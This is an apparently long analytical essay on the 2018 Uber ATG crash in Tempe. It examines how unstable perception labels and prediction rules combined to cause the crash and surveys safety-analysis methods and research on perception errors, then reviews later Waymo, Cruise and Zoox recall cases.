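Extrapolating the movement of unknown objects would have delayed the car only slightly, although the label was "other" for the whole second after the lidar first detected her. If the software had needed half a second of positions to predict her path, it would have predicted the crossing from 4.7 seconds before impact and begun to brake gently. But at 4.2 seconds the label changed to "vehicle", the software discarded the positions, and the new prediction put her outside the Volvo's path again. Half a second of braking at 2 m/s² would have taken about 2 mph off the car's speed. Even if the car had not sped up again, it would have reached her about 0.2 seconds later, enough time for her to walk little more than a foot.

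Without action suppression, the system would have started its gradual slowdown and sounded its alert a second earlier. The NTSB does not say how quickly the car would have slowed. If it had slowed at 3.7 m/s², the rate implied by the last two speed readings, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. The earlier alert would have sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the operator looked up anyway. If the system had kept action suppression but been allowed to brake to lessen an impact, it would have slowed the car by less than half a mile per hour under the old jerk limit.

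### ATG's re-simulation

ATG re-simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, ATG said that the new version labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. ATG also said that the software began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The final report adds that this prevented the crash in the simulation.

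The timing is plausible because, four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², far below ATG's limit for an emergency. A car that brakes this early never triggers the emergency rules, so the removal of action suppression, the new permission to brake for mitigation and the higher jerk limit probably did not affect the simulation's result. The improvement probably came from perception and prediction.

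But the result does not show which mattered, the retained history or the crossing goal, because the new software combined both with other changes that the NTSB does not list. It also produced the right label only 0.7 seconds after the lidar's original first detection. The old prediction rules might have been good enough with a correct label that early, or the new rules might have worked even with the old, unstable labels.

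Two more simulations could have separated these explanations, one combining the old perception software with the new prediction rules and the other combining the new software with the old rules. ATG had the recording, but the NTSB does not mention any such tests. Making the old and new parts run together might have taken some engineering work, but these tests would have been the most direct way to find out whether the learned part or the written rules had to change.

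The NTSB's two reports describe ATG's simulation slightly differently. The earlier one says ATG simulated the sensor data from the crash, while the final report says it simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. If ATG only replayed the recording, the data would not have changed when the simulated car slowed down, so ATG would have had to calculate the rest of the stop separately. This is a minor concern with 76 metres available. It matters more that ATG ran the test itself, on a scene it already knew well.

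### But-for causes and shares of blame

A fault is a but-for cause of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. If the Tempe crash required both unstable labels and the history reset, then each fault was a but-for cause, because either stable labels or a retained history would have prevented the crash. It is plausible but not established that both were required. Stable labels might not have prevented the crash if they were wrong, and the system might have given the lane goal more weight than the retained history.

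Removing either of the two faults would have prevented the crash, so a but-for analysis that counts each as 100% responsible gives a total of 200%. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among participants, avoids this double counting. A factor's Shapley value is the change in the result when that factor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

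We score a crash as 1 and no crash as 0. If we add the unstable labels first, the result stays 0, and adding the history reset then changes it to 1. In the opposite order, the result stays 0 after the reset and changes to 1 when we add the labels. Each fault's average contribution is therefore (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2.

The calculation's result of one half does not show that machine learning was half responsible, because the calculation also gives one half to each of two faults when either would have been enough alone. ATG's emergency rules are nearly an example. At 1.2 seconds before impact, suppression and the rule against mitigation were each enough to rule out hard braking, so neither was a but-for cause of the failure to brake hard at that moment.

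| Faults present | Result if both are necessary | Result if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley share of each** | **1/2** | **1/2** |
| **Faults to repair** | **Either one** | **Both** |

The shares are the same whether the crash requires both faults or either one is enough, but the repairs needed differ. If the crash requires both, the perception team or the prediction team can prevent it by fixing its own fault. If either fault is enough, the crash still happens unless both are fixed.

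The shares also depend on how many factors we list. If the crash also required a distracted operator, as the NTSB's findings suggest, the unstable labels, the history reset and the distraction would each get one third. The classifier's share would fall from 50% to 33%, even though the classifier would be no better.

To decide which team should act, ATG needed to know what each repair would cost, how reliably it would work and how many other crashes it might prevent. Retraining the classifier on people pushing bicycles would help mainly in similar scenes. Keeping the tracking history would help with any object whose label changed, including objects missing from the training data, though it could also preserve positions that had been matched to the wrong object. This wider benefit is a good reason to change the rule that discarded the history, even if the classifier is equally to blame.

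### Searching for dangerous combinations

A person can reason through eight changes to one crash by hand, but not through every combination of scene and perception output. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for the hazard boundary, which separates the combinations that lead to a safety violation from those that do not. A mistake can be on the safe side of this boundary. In the paper's example, a car that misidentifies an animal on the road as a pedestrian still stops.

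The team used Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. They replaced the output of Pylot's learned obstacle detector with output from the search program, so the program could test mistakes that the current detector might never make but a future version could. Seven parameters described the scene, including the weather and the number of pedestrians, and 22 described the tracks of up to two detected obstacles. A simulation counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

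Similar inputs can produce different results, partly because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random. The researchers therefore defined a region as unsafe if more than 10% of the combinations in it led to a violation. Their program evolved two populations, one of scenes and one of detector outputs, and paired members of each to find points near the 10% boundary. They compared it with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves scenes and outputs together, and with random search. They ran each method ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run.

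The table shows the average number of distinct points each method found per run, using the researchers' least strict requirement for counting two points as distinct.

| Maximum distance from the boundary | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The new method was much better at mapping the boundary broadly, but the genetic algorithm was better at finding points very close to it. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing time, even though they covered only one driving system and one safety requirement.

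The search could not have reproduced the Tempe failure. Each generated obstacle kept one label and moved in a straight line across the camera image. With at most two obstacles, the program could imitate one label change by ending one track and starting another, but it could not imitate a label that changed back and forth for several seconds. To find such failures, engineers would have to add the timing of label changes to the search, which would make an already large search space much larger.

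### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

A simpler approach keeps the planner fixed and measures how much a perception error changes its plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive, given the map and the objects around it. They ran it once with the true objects and once with a detector's output, and then compared the two sets of predictions. Their score, PKL, is

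PKL = Σ D( plan given true objects ‖ plan given detected objects )

The sum covers moments in roughly the next four seconds. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner, given the true objects, assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian and these probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it misses a distant parked car and the probability of stopping falls only to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. A count of missed objects would treat the two errors as equal.

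Philion and his co-authors trained the planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. When they removed vehicles from the detections, PKL penalised the loss of close and fast-moving vehicles more heavily, while the dataset's own detection score hardly changed. They then chose 75 scenes in which the two scores differed on which set of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to judge. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This supports the metric, but the workers were not driving experts, and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

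PKL might have missed the main problem in Tempe. The planner's input had eight layers: three for the map and five for the positions of detected objects over the previous two seconds. None of them gave an object's class. If a detector had placed Herzberg correctly but kept changing her label, the planner would have received the same input as with a perfect detector, and the score would have been 0. The planner also received two seconds of positions even when labels changed, so it could not have reproduced ATG's history reset.

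*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same perception output can get a different score with a different planner, so engineers should compare scores only if they come from the same planner. For Tempe, they would have had to use ATG's own prediction and planning rules. The flickering labels would have scored badly under those rules but might have scored well under rules that kept the object's history. The score would have measured how well the classifier and the rules worked together, not the classifier alone.

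Later metrics replace the planner's full output with more specific measures of danger. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe detection errors from unsafe ones. Its planning-aware score counts only visible objects that strongly affect the car's planned movement. It compares the corners of the detected and true boxes instead of their centres, with a margin of 0.5 metres. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane detection in one safety score, because an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. On DeepAccident, a dataset for accident research, this score identified dangerous errors that conventional metrics missed.

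*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each error by the effort a car would need to avoid the resulting collision. Engineers can use these scores in open-loop tests, which compare detections with the true objects without running a planner. In a closed-loop test, the car can correct its plan as new data arrive, so an early error may be harmless. In Tempe, effort would have been a useful warning sign, because the deceleration needed to stop rose from under 2 m/s² to more than 8 m/s² while the car kept almost the same speed.

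### Judging an error while the car is driving

A test engineer can compare detections with the true scene afterwards, but a car on the road has only its own perception. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor designed for this situation. A car that made a safety manoeuvre after every perception failure would hardly be able to drive, so the monitor is meant to react only when a failure makes the planned route more dangerous.

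The monitor first looks for signs of a failure, such as a radar detection that the camera does not confirm. It then generates other plausible versions of the scene and predicts how each would develop. Let *A* be the risk of the car's plan in the scene it perceives, *B* the risk in a plausible alternative, and *θ* the highest acceptable risk. The relative scenario risk is

P( *B* > *θ* | *A* ≤ *θ* )

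This is the probability that the plan is too risky in the alternative scene, given that it looks acceptable in the perceived one.

Suppose such a monitor had detected that Herzberg's label was changing and had treated all four classes as equally likely. Suppose also that the plan looked safe in the perceived scene, that only the "pedestrian" versions contained a danger, and that half of the predicted paths in those versions led in front of the car. The relative scenario risk would then have been 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Because the car could hit a person at 44 mph, this would be a good reason to slow down. But the result depends on the predictor. With ATG's predictor, which did not include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, the monitor might have generated few dangerous paths and calculated a risk close to zero.

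Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 failure scenarios they created in the NuPlan driving simulator. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best existing method they tried. The monitor relies on the assumption that at least one part of the perception system is right. This was partly true in Tempe, because the system located Herzberg but never labeled her correctly.

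Another kind of monitor forecasts a safety measure for the whole car. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) uses the example of a vehicle that must stay within 5 metres of a centreline. The monitor predicts the remaining margin over the next several time steps, so the system can block a learned component's output or take other action before a violation. For Tempe, a suitable measure would have been the expected gap between the car and the object ahead. A monitor could have calculated this gap from the lidar positions, provided it kept them whenever the object's label changed.

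Even a correct warning about uncertainty may not be worth acting on. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) estimates the expected planning gain, which is roughly how much the planner's cost would fall, on average, if the car could resolve its uncertainty about the scene. Suppose driving on costs 100 if a person crosses and nothing otherwise, while gentle braking costs 5 either way. With a 4% chance of a crossing, driving on has an expected cost of 4, so the planner does not brake. If the uncertainty were resolved first, the planner would brake only when a person was going to cross, at an expected cost of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The expected planning gain is therefore 3.8.

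By this measure, the useful distinction was whether the object in the left through lane was a pedestrian, because only that label could have led ATG's software to predict a crossing. Distinguishing a vehicle from a bicycle would not have helped, because the software predicted the same path for both.

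## Classifying the perception output as a contribution to the hazard

Planning-based scores measure how much a perception error changes a car's plan, but not what kind of error it was or who should correct it. To classify errors, Smith and colleagues define hazard contribution modes, which are categories for the ways a machine-learning component's output can lead a system into a hazardous state. They do not analyse the Tempe crash, so applying their modes here is an interpretation of the NTSB's log.

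An output's mode depends on whether it was expected and whether it was accurate. Output is expected if the component performs at least as well in use as it did in validation, on the kinds of input its requirements cover. It is unexpected if nobody anticipated it or saw anything like it in validation. The table gives an example of each mode from Smith and colleagues.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane detector correctly locates lane markings that are no longer in force, and the car leaves its lane |
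| Expected with error | On an ordinary road, sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

Two of the modes involve accurate output because a component can do what its developers trained it to do and still contribute to a hazard. An analysis that lists only component failures would miss these cases.

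### Accuracy, requirements and safety

Smith and colleagues distinguish three limits on a component's error. The accuracy bounds set how close an output must be to the right answer to count as accurate. The requirement is the largest error the specification allows, which may be greater than the accuracy bounds. The safety threshold is the error beyond which the whole system can enter a hazardous state.

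Suppose a component estimates the distance to a person standing 30 metres ahead. Estimates within 0.5 metres count as accurate, and the requirement allows errors of up to 2 metres. The planner stops the car 0.3 metres short of the estimated position, so any overestimate of more than 0.3 metres is unsafe.

| Estimate (m) | Accurate | Meets the requirement | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
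| 30.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 29.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 31.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 33.0 | No | No | No |

The estimate of 30.4 metres is hazardous even though it is accurate, whereas the inaccurate 29-metre estimate is harmless. If the planner stopped 2 metres short instead, every estimate except 33 metres would be safe without any change to the perception component.

Labels have no such scale. Smith and colleagues note that a simple range of acceptable error may not suit classification problems, and they treat choosing a better method as outside their scope.

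### The labels, one by one

"Vehicle" was an error by any standard, and it was hazardous because it led to a lane goal.

Whether "bicycle" was a misclassification is more debatable, since a requirement might accept that label for a person pushing a bicycle. Even then, the label would have been hazardous, because it also led the system to predict travel along the lane.

"Other" may have been a reasonable output when the lidar first located Herzberg, because she was about 99 metres away and the system had very little data on her. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses almost the same situation as an example. If a vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise the object. If the object is unfamiliar and seems able to move, the car should also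 leave a very large margin.

ATG's rules did the opposite, because a label that meant "not identified" had the same effect on the car as one that meant "not moving". The National Academies wrote seven years after the crash, but ATG needed no new technology to slow a car down. The main drawback of slowing for every unidentified object is that the car might slow very often.

Classifying the pedestrian as "other" still counts as an error under the definitions of Smith and colleagues. It fits their description of output that is inaccurate, operationally acceptable and unsafe.

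The National Academies also recommend that learned components report calibrated uncertainty. If a component gives a 99% probability that its list of possible destinations includes a pedestrian's true one, the list should include it in 99% of such cases. ATG's system never listed the other side of the road as a possible destination for Herzberg.

A single "other" label did no harm by itself, because the car could still have stopped in time with ordinary braking begun up to three seconds later. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a momentary error is not necessarily hazardous, since the car can often compensate by braking harder afterwards. They therefore classify patterns of errors over time, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle.

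The label changes need this kind of analysis because each change involves two outputs. An engineer who assigned a mode to each label separately would not record the changes.

### Expected or unexpected

ATG's engineers evidently expected labels to change, because the software had a rule for handling the changes. The class "other" and the one-second pause for false alarms also show that ATG designed for perception errors. On this evidence, the label changes belong in the category "expected with error."

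However, the example of the pedestrian in dark clothing closely resembles the Tempe crash, in which Herzberg was also wearing dark clothing at night. Smith and colleagues class the example as unexpected with error and describe it as an edge case, a rare situation that validation can miss even when average scores are good. But the detector in the example misses the person completely, whereas ATG's lidar located Herzberg and the software gave her the wrong labels. Darkness also affects a lidar less than a camera, because a lidar supplies its own light.

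ATG's validation records could show whether the label changes in Tempe were expected, but the records are not public. The changes were expected if labels for people pushing bicycles had often changed in tests. If those labels had been stable, the changes were unexpected, even though ATG had a rule for them. The company may have anticipated an occasional change but not several in little more than a second.

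The remedy depends partly on whether a mode was expected. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent the expected modes, for example with better training data or by penalising hazardous errors during training. Handling the unexpected modes depends more on runtime protection, such as monitors, backup components and ways to disengage the learned component. In Tempe, a prediction rule that could cope with changing labels would have been useful whether or not ATG had expected the labels to change so often.

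### The safety threshold depends on the receiving rule

If the software had changed Herzberg's label to "pedestrian" instead of "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact and kept it, the label would have been accurate, but the change would still have reset her history. If the software then needed a full second to measure her speed, it would have predicted the crossing 1.6 seconds before impact. That would have been too late for ordinary braking, which had to start at least 2.2 seconds before impact.

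If the software had kept the pedestrian's tracking history, it would already have had 2.6 seconds of lidar positions when the label changed. It could have predicted immediately that she would cross, and the car could have stopped.

Let *T* be the time before impact at which the label becomes "pedestrian" for good, and *h* the number of seconds of positions needed to measure her speed. The car can stop if

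history discarded: *T* ≥ 2.2 + *h*

history kept: *T* ≥ 2.2

The second condition assumes that *h* is at most 3 seconds, the amount of lidar tracking available by 2.2 seconds before impact. The results below use an *h* of 1 second.

| "Pedestrian" from | History discarded | History kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s before impact | Car can stop | Car can stop |
| 2.6 s before impact | Car cannot stop | Car can stop |
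| 1.5 s before impact | Car cannot stop | Car cannot stop |

At 2.6 seconds, the same accurate label is hazardous under one rule and safe under the other. This is less certain for the labels in the actual log because of the lane goal.

The mode of a label therefore depends on the rest of the system as well as the classifier. Smith and colleagues partly recognise this. They write that engineers should derive a component's safety threshold from the threshold for the whole system, and that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on its interactions with other components. But they don't analyse those interactions, which they consider outside their scope. That limit is sensible for a first framework, but in Tempe the labels were dangerous mostly because of such interactions.

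Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured this dependence on recorded driving data. They ran the same detector at low and high image resolution and compared the decisions that followed:

value = loss from the low-resolution decision − loss from the high-resolution decision

A negative value means that the higher resolution led to a worse decision. In one scene, with a value of −4.44, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the low-resolution one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the system estimated its position wrongly, so the car braked hard unnecessarily.

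Across the tests, 34% to 62% of the switches to high resolution that affected the loss increased it. The same change in perception could also have opposite values for two receiving systems. Most changes had no effect; with one braking controller, only 273 of 3,376 frames had a nonzero value. Pham Cong and Ho score one decision at a time with the earlier history held fixed, so their measure could not have captured the harm done by ATG's reset rule.

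Engineers can set a threshold by working backwards from the collision, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do. In their example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stopped vehicle and needs to brake at only 1 m/s², but can brake at up to 8 m/s². They calculate that interruptions in braking totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash. Engineers can then limit how long the detector may miss the vehicle.

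In this example, several short interruptions are less dangerous than one long one, because the car brakes harder each time it resumes. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds and two interruptions totalling 4 seconds both lead to an impact at 6 metres per second. Under ATG's reset rule, short errors could be worse than a long one, because each change of label restarted the measurement of Herzberg's speed. A limit on total error time that was safe for the car in the example could therefore have been unsafe for ATG's car.

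*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* avoids this dependence by using metrics that can be computed without a planner. They measure effort as the peak deceleration needed to avoid a missed object, or the speed the car would lose by braking for a false detection. An engineer could apply the same limit regardless of which software received the perception output. But these metrics ignore an object's class, so they would probably have recorded no error for Herzberg while the lidar was locating her correctly.

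Engineers can also test the receiving software directly. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert hypothetical objects into a scene and check whether the planner's action would change. They use the results to decide which parts of an image to examine at high resolution. Under ATG's rules, an object labelled "other" in the left through lane would not have changed the plan, so this method would have given Herzberg's position low priority. But if ATG's engineers had run the same test offline, the result could have alerted them that the car ignored unidentified objects one lane away.

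### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise in a vehicle even when nothing has broken. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, meaning that either the specification was inadequate or a part did not perform well enough. An insufficiency may produce hazardous behaviour only in a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

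In Tempe, the wrong labels were a performance insufficiency. The missing crossing goal, the reset rule and the limits on emergency braking were insufficiencies of specification, because the software did what its engineers had specified. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The bicycle made her hard to classify, and the software could not assign her a crossing goal because she was not at a crosswalk.

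This approach applies equally to learned components and written rules. For example, *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) uses the standard's methods to examine a trajectory planner.

The reset rule is harder to classify, because a change of label could trigger it even if nothing on the road changed. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes triggering conditions as external factors, such as unusual road users, weather and glare, and classifies insufficient outputs inside the system separately. Engineers who listed only external conditions might think of a person pushing a bicycle but overlook repeated changes of label, which could happen with many other kinds of object.

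ISO published the standard four years after the crash, so it describes what developers can do now and not a rule that ATG broke.

### Process models and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. According to its handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), unsafe interactions can cause an accident even if no component has failed.

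*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) summarises the method in four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the system's controllers and feedback loops, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. A control action is unsafe if its absence, presence, timing or duration leads to a hazard.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that each controller contains a process model, which is its information about what it controls and the surroundings, and a control algorithm, which determines how it acts on that information.

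The main unsafe control action in Tempe was the failure to brake, and its cause changed as the Volvo approached Herzberg. Until she reached the Volvo's lane, the process model wrongly represented her as an object that would stay in the next lane. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the model correctly predicted a collision, but the control algorithm withheld braking.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) derives a safety constraint for automatic emergency braking from the same kind of unsafe action. The constraint requires the system to signal the brakes when an object is approaching and the system has detected an imminent collision. ATG's action suppression violated this constraint by design.

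Analysts can also use STPA to find the problem with labels before a crash. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes context tables, in which analysts list combinations of values in the process model and decide whether a control action would be hazardous in each. ATG's software had four labels, and each could be new or already held for some time, which gives eight combinations. For a person away from a crosswalk and walking towards the car's lane, failing to brake in time is hazardous in all eight. ATG's rules could reliably predict the crossing in only one, a "pedestrian" label already held for some time. An analyst could have found this without knowing how often the classifier made mistakes.

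STPA is less useful for separating the learned component's contribution from that of the written rules, because the wrong labels and the reset rule both made the process model inaccurate. It also takes a lot of work. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), which uses STPA to search for triggering conditions, attributes the large number of scenarios to the method's distinctions between types of cause.

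Hazard analysis of this kind is still uncommon for software with learned components. Hong and colleagues recommend treating a learned model as an unreliable module and adding safeguards around it, but they report that developers seldom look for hazards in advance. When they analysed an app that recommends hiking trails, a language model produced a list of 1,159 hazards, which they reduced to 50 under human supervision. Using a language model makes the work faster, but a person still has to judge which hazards matter.

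Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, criticise current methods because they examine models and training data in isolation. They applied STPA to three kinds of machine-learning system and found that its main concepts needed only a few adaptations.

### A worksheet for three moments

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for recording such an analysis. It adapts hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in which experts consider how each part of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour. Its worksheet for an underwater vehicle lists the part, deviation, hazard, cause and mitigation. One mitigation is to keep a maximum safe distance when the system is uncertain.

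The worksheet here adds the assumption in the receiving rule and who could correct the problem. It covers three moments in the Tempe log.

| | 5.2 s before impact | 3.8 to 2.7 s before impact | 1.2 s before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | "Other" | "Vehicle" and "other", alternating | "Bicycle" |
| **Deviation** | Person not identified | Wrong and unstable labels | Wrong or debatable label |
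| **Assumption in the receiving rule** | An unidentified object will stay where it is | Positions from before a label change are unusable | The hazard may be a false alarm |
| **System response** | No braking for her | No braking for her | Braking withheld for one second |
| **Mode** | Expected with error, hazardous if it persists | Expected with error, as a sequence | None |
| **Who can fix it** | Prediction engineers | Perception and prediction engineers | Engineers responsible for emergency braking |

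The incorrect "bicycle" label at 1.2 seconds has no hazard contribution mode because a "pedestrian" label would have led to the same emergency rules and the same pause.

At 5.2 seconds, better perception might also have helped, but the prediction rule has to be safe even when a distant object remains unidentified.

The alternating labels are the hardest case because either group of engineers could have acted. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off among the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. Neither group can make that trade-off alone, so someone with authority over both has to make it.

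The worksheet may also need more entries. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) says that machine-learning components in the Volvo predicted the paths of objects as well as classifying them. The NTSB does not establish this for the crash car. If the paper is right, the predicted path was also a learned output and should have its own mode.

### Whether separate records encourage blame

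Recording the perception output separately from the prediction rule that received it might only help each team blame the other. Perception engineers could argue that the rule should have tolerated changes in classification because no classifier is perfect, and prediction engineers could reply that nobody can predict a path from labels that keep changing.

Both arguments are reasonable, which is why the worksheet includes the assumption that connects the two components. Engineers can turn that assumption into a condition with a number from each team: the minimum label duration *d* that perception guarantees, and the *h* seconds of positions that prediction needs after each change. Prediction can then work only if

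*d* ≥ *h*

Some of the labels the system gave Herzberg lasted only 0.3 or 0.4 seconds. If prediction needed a second, the two components were incompatible, and the teams could have discovered this without deciding whose fault it was. They could have made the labels last longer, reduced the time needed for prediction or stopped discarding the history. If one team could not say how long its labels lasted, or the other how long prediction needed, that would also have been worth knowing before a road test.

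Separate checks without such a shared condition can give misleading results. *RTAMT* (2025) describes formal requirements for a robot's perception, planner and controller, which engineers can use to locate a fault. In one experiment, researchers deliberately gave the planner wrong waypoints. The robot hit a desk, and the check on the planner identified the problem.

That check requires the planned path to stay a minimum distance from every object over a set period. In Tempe, the planner would have failed the check if the engineers had used Herzberg's actual positions, but it would have passed for most of the approach if they had used the positions ATG's software predicted for her.

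A worksheet cannot stop people from blaming each other if their company rewards blame. Ryan and colleagues argue for a just culture, in which employees can report problems without fear of blame. They also cite an earlier analysis of the crash, which found that ATG staff were discouraged from raising safety concerns or lacked the power to do so. In those conditions, engineers might have left the worksheet's most important entries blank.

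Ryan and colleagues also modeled who was responsible for what in Tempe, including risk assessment, monitoring the operator and warning of a collision. They had to assign ATG's human tasks to the company as a whole because public documents do not name the people who performed them.

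## Later crashes and systems with learned planning

Several companies have since run driverless cars in American cities, and some of their failures resemble the one in Tempe, in that one part of the software produced a poor output and another part responded to it badly. Most of the evidence comes from recall reports, in which companies must describe to NHTSA the safety defects they find in their vehicles and the remedies. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wrote the reports on their own cars, often in a few sentences, and none said which parts of the software were learned. The reports can therefore show that the software applied an unsuitable rule to a poor output, but not that machine learning produced the output.

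### A new prediction method and an old rule

The clearest later case involved no collision. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights stopped flashing or the bus retracted its stop arm. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the older features then made the car move.

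| | Old priorities | New priorities |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prediction method** | No known problem | No test reported |
| **New prediction method** | Car could drive past the bus | Corrected, according to Waymo |

The problem occurred only with both the new predictions and the old priorities, so Waymo could have changed either to fix it. It changed the priorities so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. This is better evidence than ATG's re-simulation of the Tempe crash, which changed perception and prediction together. However, Waymo's update also included other improvements around school buses.

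The new predictions may have been more accurate than the old ones, and engineers who tested the prediction software alone might have seen only an improvement. Waymo does not say that the predictions became less accurate. Its engineers found the problem in October, when they investigated why the company's cars were passing school buses more often. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations.

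A later incident fits the pattern poorly because the wrong label came from a person rather than a classifier. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The software still determined how the car responded to the label, and a designer could have required a second opinion before the car passed what might be a school bus.

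### Two collisions involving Cruise

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The software had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep going, and based its prediction for the whole bus on that. The bus was slowing down, and the car began to brake too late.

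ATG's software ignored old positions that were still useful, while Cruise's relied on an old observation after newer evidence had contradicted it. Software therefore has to keep an object's history and also discard predictions that no longer fit, as a multiple-model tracker does. Cruise updated its cars two days after the collision and determined that the problem would not recur, but it did not describe the change.

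The company's other case is closer to Tempe, because a misclassification led to the wrong response. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but still hit them. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its collision detection software chose the car's response to an impact based on factors such as who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic. The software misclassified this impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over after its initial stop and dragged the pedestrian forward.

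In Tempe, the system had about a second in which hard braking could still help. The Cruise car had already stopped, and staying where it was would have given the software or a remote employee time to work out what it had hit. Pulling over is much harder to defend when a person may be under the car, though it is a sensible response to many impacts because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another collision.

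Cruise updated the collision detection software and said that the car would have stayed still with the update. But this software both classified the impact and chose the response, so it is unclear which function Cruise changed. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A failure that rare is hard to find by test driving, which is a reason to examine the rule for each class of impact in advance.

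### A lost person and a confident prediction

A 2025 Zoox case most closely resembles the loss of tracking history in Tempe. On 8 May, an electric scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting a person lying right next to the car when it was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second.

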